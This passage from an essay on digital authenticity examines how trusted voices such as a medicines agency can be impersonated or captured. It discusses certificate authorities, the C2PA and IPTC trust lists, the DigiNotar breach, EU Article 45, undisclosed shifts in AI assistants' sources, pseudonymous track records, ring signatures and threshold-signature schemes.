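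Habits that protect patients from impostors could make it harder for such critics to be heard. If people believed only large organisations with familiar names, a government that controlled those organisations would have less to fear from anyone else. The danger to critics would be even greater if the government also controlled certification. But independence doesn't make creators reliable, as the Minnesota video shows. Their value as a check depends on whether people can compare their claims with evidence from other sources.

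### A larger prize for whoever takes over

Someone else can also use an honest speaker's credibility. As more people rely on one voice, impersonating it or taking it over becomes more valuable, so the honest-signal condition can fail even if the speaker's protection hasn't changed.

Suppose ten regional agencies each serve 100,000 patients. Being believed by one region's patients is worth 100 to an impostor, but taking over an agency costs at least 160, so an attack loses money. If a single national agency replaces all ten and still costs 160 to take over, being believed by its patients is worth 1,000, and the impostor makes a profit of 840.

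But a national agency could afford much better security than a regional one. With ten budgets combined, it might pay for secure signing hardware, round-the-clock staff and two-person approval. If this raised the cost of the cheapest attack above 1,000, concentration would leave patients no worse protected against an attacker who weighs costs against gains. It might even make them safer. If each regional agency had a 1% chance of being taken over in a given year, an average of 10,000 patients a year would receive a false message. If a national agency had a 0.1% chance, the average would be 1,000. But that average combines many years with no false message and an occasional year in which a million patients receive one at once.

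Taking over a single national voice can also be worth more than ten times as much to an impostor as taking over one of ten regional agencies. If an impostor takes over one regional agency, the other nine can deny the message, and patients who hear the denials may ignore it. A single national voice has no equals to contradict it. Some attacks also don't get much harder as the security budget grows, since a bribe or a threat to the right official might work however good the signing hardware is.

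An attacker may be able to take control of a trusted voice without breaking in. A wealthy buyer can acquire a newspaper, and a government can appoint a loyal director to a public agency. The newspaper's domain name, signing keys and subscribers usually stay with it. Readers who check the signature will correctly learn that the same organisation published the story, but not that its new owner has dismissed its fact-checkers. They may go on trusting the newspaper for years because of the fact-checkers' past work. Twitter's blue ticks lost their meaning within days of the policy change because the fakes were obvious, but a careful new owner would make changes that are harder to notice.

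A second voice can limit the damage, as Gary Gensler's separate account did after the false SEC announcement. An agency could arrange the same protection by giving a hospital association or an independent safety board its own keys, staff and audience, with permission to contradict the agency in public. This would reduce the value of taking over the agency, but only if patients knew the second voice before they needed it.

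## Who decides which speakers count as authentic, and can that power be spread?

A hospital association can publicly contradict the medicines agency, but its signature helps patients only if their phones accept it. Several organisations influence whether phones accept a signature, and each could also make the agency look unverified or an impostor look genuine.

| Who | How they could make the agency look unverified | How they could make an impostor look genuine |
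|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority | Refuse or revoke the agency's certificate | Certify an impostor's key in the agency's name |
| Browser or phone maker | Stop trusting the authority that certified the agency | Keep trusting a careless authority |
| Social media platform | Remove the agency's credentials or badge | Give a badge to a false account |
| Government | Order an authority to revoke the certificate | Order an authority to issue a false one |
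| C2PA | Keep the agency's camera or software out of its programme | Approve an insecure product or a careless authority |

Somebody needs these powers in order to remove careless certifiers from the trust list. The policy of CCADB, a database of certificate authorities that browser makers use, lets a browser maker disable or remove an authority that breaks the rules. Mozilla requires authorities to follow the public forums where people discuss requests to join its list, and outsiders can at least read the arguments there.

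### The C2PA trust list in 2026

C2PA's trust list contains certificate authorities, which certify products such as cameras and editing software. According to C2PA (2025), any organisation that runs an authority and meets its certificate policy can join the list. A company that wants a certificate for its product must first pass C2PA's conformance programme. Applicants sign a legal agreement and supply evidence such as diagrams and documentation (Content Authenticity Initiative, *C2PA conformance program*).

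On 1 January 2026, C2PA froze the temporary list that early products had relied on. But according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, C2PA's own Verify website still used the frozen list after that date, so a product certified only under the new rules could apparently look unknown there. Whether a product is recognized therefore depends on which list the checking software uses.

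Each certificate authority sets its own prices, so C2PA's *FAQs* don't list one. Grove, who heads the authority SSL.com, says in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates* that it now gives approved products a free one-year certificate at the basic security level, with up to 10,000 time stamps. Companies that need the next level must ask about the enterprise tier, according to SSL.com's *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*. Grove has a commercial interest in wider adoption, but is probably right that high prices would keep small developers out.

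Applicants also have to pay for the engineering work and paperwork. The programme deliberately relied on companies' own reports. Shortly before the June 2025 launch, Scott Perry, who helped design the programme, said that "we don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable" (Trust over IP, *EGWG 2025-05-15*, 2025). He said that independent checks and a fee for the programme itself would come later.

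C2PA's steering committee governs the programme. C2PA's *Membership* lists the committee's eleven members: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic. Seats are by invitation (C2PA, 2025) and cost $35,000 a year on top of Linux Foundation membership, under the October membership agreement (C2PA, 2025). Under an earlier charter from the Joint Development Foundation, the coalition's legal home, the committee sought consensus and otherwise decided by a three-quarters vote. If all eleven members voted under that rule, any three could block a decision. Appeals went back to the chair and the same committee.

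These companies compete, which makes it harder for one of them to shut out a rival. But the BBC is the only news organisation on the committee, and no human rights group has a seat. Several members also run platforms, so they control whether audiences there see credentials. One of them, TikTok, had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated by July, according to C2PA.

### One bad certifier

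In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that all the major browsers trusted, and issued at least 531 false certificates. One of them, created on 10 July, covered Google's domains. Anyone who held it and controlled a user's internet connection could pose as Gmail without triggering a warning in most browsers. Investigators found that about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, had encountered this certificate, which suggests someone was intercepting Iranians' e-mail on a large scale.

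DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but didn't warn the public. The attack came to light in late August only because Google had programmed Chrome to accept certificates for Google's own sites from just a few authorities, and a user in Iran reported the resulting warning. A medicines agency's site would not have had this protection.

Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and it was bankrupt within weeks. This also affected genuine speakers such as the Dutch government, which used DigiNotar's certificates on many of its websites and had to replace them in a hurry. At the government's request, Microsoft waited an extra week to send computers in the Netherlands the update that removed DigiNotar.

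### The dispute over Article 45

Browser makers could remove DigiNotar quickly because no law required them to trust it. The European Union later considered limiting that freedom. Article 45 of its eIDAS regulation on electronic identification, as amended in 2024, requires browsers to recognise qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs) and display the name of the website's owner. Certifiers that national authorities approve and supervise issue these certificates.

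Supporters, including the European Commission and European certificate sellers, argued that people should be able to see which legal entity runs a website. They also objected to a few mostly American companies deciding which European certifiers the public could trust. Approved certifiers face regular audits and can be liable for damage they cause.

Mozilla and more than 500 researchers opposed the draft, warning that every browser in the EU would have to accept a certifier approved by any one member state. A government that controlled such a certifier could obtain a false certificate and read people's encrypted traffic at home and abroad. The critics also objected to a clause that stopped browsers from imposing extra security requirements on these certificates. Official supervision might not be enough, since DigiNotar had been accredited and had passed its audits.

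The final law partly addresses these objections. According to its preamble, browsers can still choose how to authenticate domains and encrypt traffic. A browser maker with well-founded security concerns can act against a certificate immediately, but it must notify the authorities, who can ask it to stop if they disagree. The final decision has therefore shifted partly from companies to public supervisors.

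A website can also use an ordinary certificate for its connection and a QWAC only to display its owner's name. A false QWAC alone would then not be enough to intercept traffic. This seems the safest way to comply, although Google's experiment with company names in Chrome suggests that few people would notice the name.

### People who can't get on a list

C2PA's core standard identifies products, so speakers who want to identify themselves need an additional system. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, keeps a separate trust list for news publishers. Under its November 2026 rules, it normally accepts certificates from five authorities, which must confirm that the publisher is a real organisation registered in a supported jurisdiction. Small publishers can't share a certificate through their software supplier, because listing that certificate would make all the supplier's customers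 look verified.

Publishers also need a one-year credential from IPTC. In December 2024, when IPTC last revised its rules for these credentials, it was not accepting open applications. It prioritised publishers partly by how easily it could confirm their identity and whether their market already had a verified outlet. IPTC names the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada among the first participants. This is a sensible way to test a new system, but it favours organisations that audiences already know. Freelancers without a registered company can't join, nor can exile newspapers that aren't registered in a supported country.

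Some people can't safely identify themselves. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, based on research up to mid-2025, reports that C2PA removed people and organisations from its core standard in January 2024. A separate working group took over identity a month later, and its extension can link a file to a government identity document, a professional credential or a social media account. In its own analysis of possible harms, C2PA warned that governments could issue signing certificates to all their citizens and use them to suppress speech or persecute journalists.

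C2PA replies that credentials are voluntary. Under its guidance, products should get creators' consent before collecting data, and the standard lets people remove some details, such as location. The World Privacy Forum also criticised the coalition for not publishing its criteria for the trust list, but C2PA has since released a public certificate policy.

This is a good answer to the claim that the standard forces people to identify themselves. But C2PA can't stop a company from building a product that does, or a government from requiring one. The World Privacy Forum also points out that software may treat missing or unrecognised credentials as a sign that a file is untrustworthy. One example in C2PA's design guidance shows viewers the words "untrusted edit". A researcher who had tested credentials while observing an election feared that such warnings would make people distrust genuine material.

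A witness to police violence can therefore opt out of credentials and stay anonymous, but may lose viewers, and that loss will grow as credentials become more common. Newcomers face a similar problem even if they are happy to give their names, because a certificate can prove who they are but can't give them a track record.

### Sources chosen by an assistant

AI assistants can leave the agency out of an answer even if the agency has a valid certificate and is on every list. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) describes how the companies behind these assistants can change the assistants' sources without telling anyone.

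One example is Reddit, a discussion site whose content OpenAI has paid to license. According to the analytics company Promptwatch, Reddit received an average of 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers from 18 July to 7 August 2026, and 0.52% from 14 to 17 August. The decline began the day ChatGPT changed part of how it searches for sources, but nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain what caused it. One leading explanation for a similar drop in September 2025 was a small change to Google's search engine, so one company's decision may have altered which sources another company's assistant cited.

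Another example is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's software. It appears not to have updated any article since 24 April, and more than 13,000 suggested corrections are waiting for review. One analysis found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems. If the agency recalled a medicine in May, an assistant relying on Grokipedia's article could miss the recall.

Users couldn't judge ChatGPT's reduced use of Reddit because they didn't know about it. The change might have improved its medical answers. Citation counts also don't measure how much each source influenced an answer. Newspapers and libraries choose what people see too, but as Klonick and DiResta argue, readers can more easily identify who made the choice. AI companies could regularly publish figures on the sources their assistants cite. This would cost little and reveal sudden changes, though it would also help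 people who try to get their own websites cited.

### Public logs and competing lists

Public logs do something similar for website certificates. Google's engineers developed the logs after the DigiNotar attack, and in September 2015 Google used them to find a certificate for google.com that a Symantec business had issued without permission. Finding it took a few days, compared with the seven weeks before the public learned of DigiNotar's false certificate.

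The agency would have to pay someone to watch the logs and respond at any hour. Logs also publish the names on certificates, which is harmless for a public agency but dangerous for a dissident. Logs don't help people who never received a certificate. C2PA and IPTC would help these people more by publishing every refusal and removal with the reasons, leaving out the names of applicants who wanted privacy.

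Competing trust lists would give a rejected speaker somewhere else to apply. C2PA and IPTC already have separate lists, and the EU has a list of approved certifiers. But more lists give impostors more places to try. Suppose there are five lists, each with an independent 2% chance of wrongly admitting a particular impostor. If phones accept anyone on any list, an impostor who applies to all five has a 9.6% chance of being accepted.

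Phones could instead require a speaker to appear on all five lists. The impostor would have almost no chance, but an honest newcomer with an 80% chance of getting onto each list would have only a 33% chance of getting onto all of them. Competition between lists also achieves little if phone makers enable one by default and hide the others in a menu.

### Trust without a legal name

A speaker who can't reveal their name can still use a lasting pseudonym. A blogger in an authoritarian country might sign every post with the same key for five years, without needing anyone to approve the key. The signatures prevent an impostor from borrowing the blogger's reputation, but the blogger has to build that reputation from nothing and loses control of it if the police seize the key. Details in the posts could also reveal who wrote them.

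An open record of accuracy could help new speakers, named or anonymous, earn trust faster. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes software that would collect someone's public statements, pick out factual claims, predictions and promises, and check them against primary sources and later events. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars.

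Even a short track record can be informative. If a reliable source is right 95% of the time and an unreliable one 70%, ten correct claims in a row are about 21 times as likely from the reliable source. But a speaker can earn a good score by making only safe claims or deleting mistakes, so Forethought suggests also tracking deletions and how interesting the claims are.

Pseudonyms make track records easier to fake. Someone could open 1,000 accounts and have each predict ten coin tosses at random. On average, about one account would get all ten right, and the person could abandon the rest. Charging for each account would discourage this, but it would also burden honest speakers who have little money.

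The people who run the scoring system would gain power too, because they would choose which sources settle a dispute. Forethought suggests publishing the method and letting users choose the sources they trust. It also expects badly rated speakers to attack the ratings, and perhaps to sue.

A track record doesn't help someone who speaks only once, like the technician who secretly recorded the head of the agency. Group signatures, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, prove that someone in a group signed a message without revealing which member. A manager enrols the members and can identify a signer if necessary, so a government could order the manager to unmask the technician.

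Ring signatures, introduced in 2001 by Rivest, Shamir and Yael Tauman, don't need a manager. If the agency's 200 employees all have public keys, the technician can sign the recording using their own private key and the other 199 public keys, without asking anyone. A newspaper can check that one of the 200 signed it. This keeps out impostors from outside the agency, but it can't show that the recording is genuine. It also does little to hide the technician's identity if only four people attended the meeting.

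A larger group hides the technician better but gives thieves more keys to steal. If each employee's key has a 1% chance of theft in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least one of 200 keys is 87%. The thief could then sign as "someone at the agency", and nobody could tell whose key to revoke.

### Three signatures out of five

For official announcements, where the signers can be public, the agency could require approval from any three of five people. With threshold signatures, the five signers hold separate shares of one key, and any three can together produce a single signature. This is easy for patients because their phones check that signature in the usual way.

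If each signer has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that an intruder controls at least three is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012.

The terms cover exactly three, four and five compromised signers. The total is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single signer.

But suppose all five use the same signing software, with a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes them all. The risk rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 1.1%. Adding more signers with the same software can't bring it below 1%. The agency would do better to use different devices and choose signers from different organisations, such as a hospital and a university laboratory. A minister who could dismiss all five would also be a shared weakness.

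Requiring three of the five officials to sign also delays warnings. If each has a 60% chance of responding within 15 minutes at night, and they respond independently, there is a 68% chance that at least three will. If any one of them could issue the warning alone, the chance of issuing it in that time would be 99%. And three officials who wanted to hide a problem could block a warning by refusing to sign.

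The agency could let one official issue a temporary warning that expires after a day unless two others sign it, but always require three signatures for an all-clear. A false warning could still make patients miss a day's tablets. If any of the five officials could issue a warning alone, an intruder would have a 23% chance of controlling at least one of them. Giving this power only to the official on duty would reduce the risk to 5%.

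Phones could apply the same rule to trust lists by accepting speakers who appear on at least three of the five. With the earlier figures, the impostor's chance of being accepted would fall to about 0.008%, while the honest newcomer's would rise to 94%. This works only if each list's operator decides independently. If four operators copied C2PA's list, the chances would return to 80% for the newcomer and 2% for the impostor.
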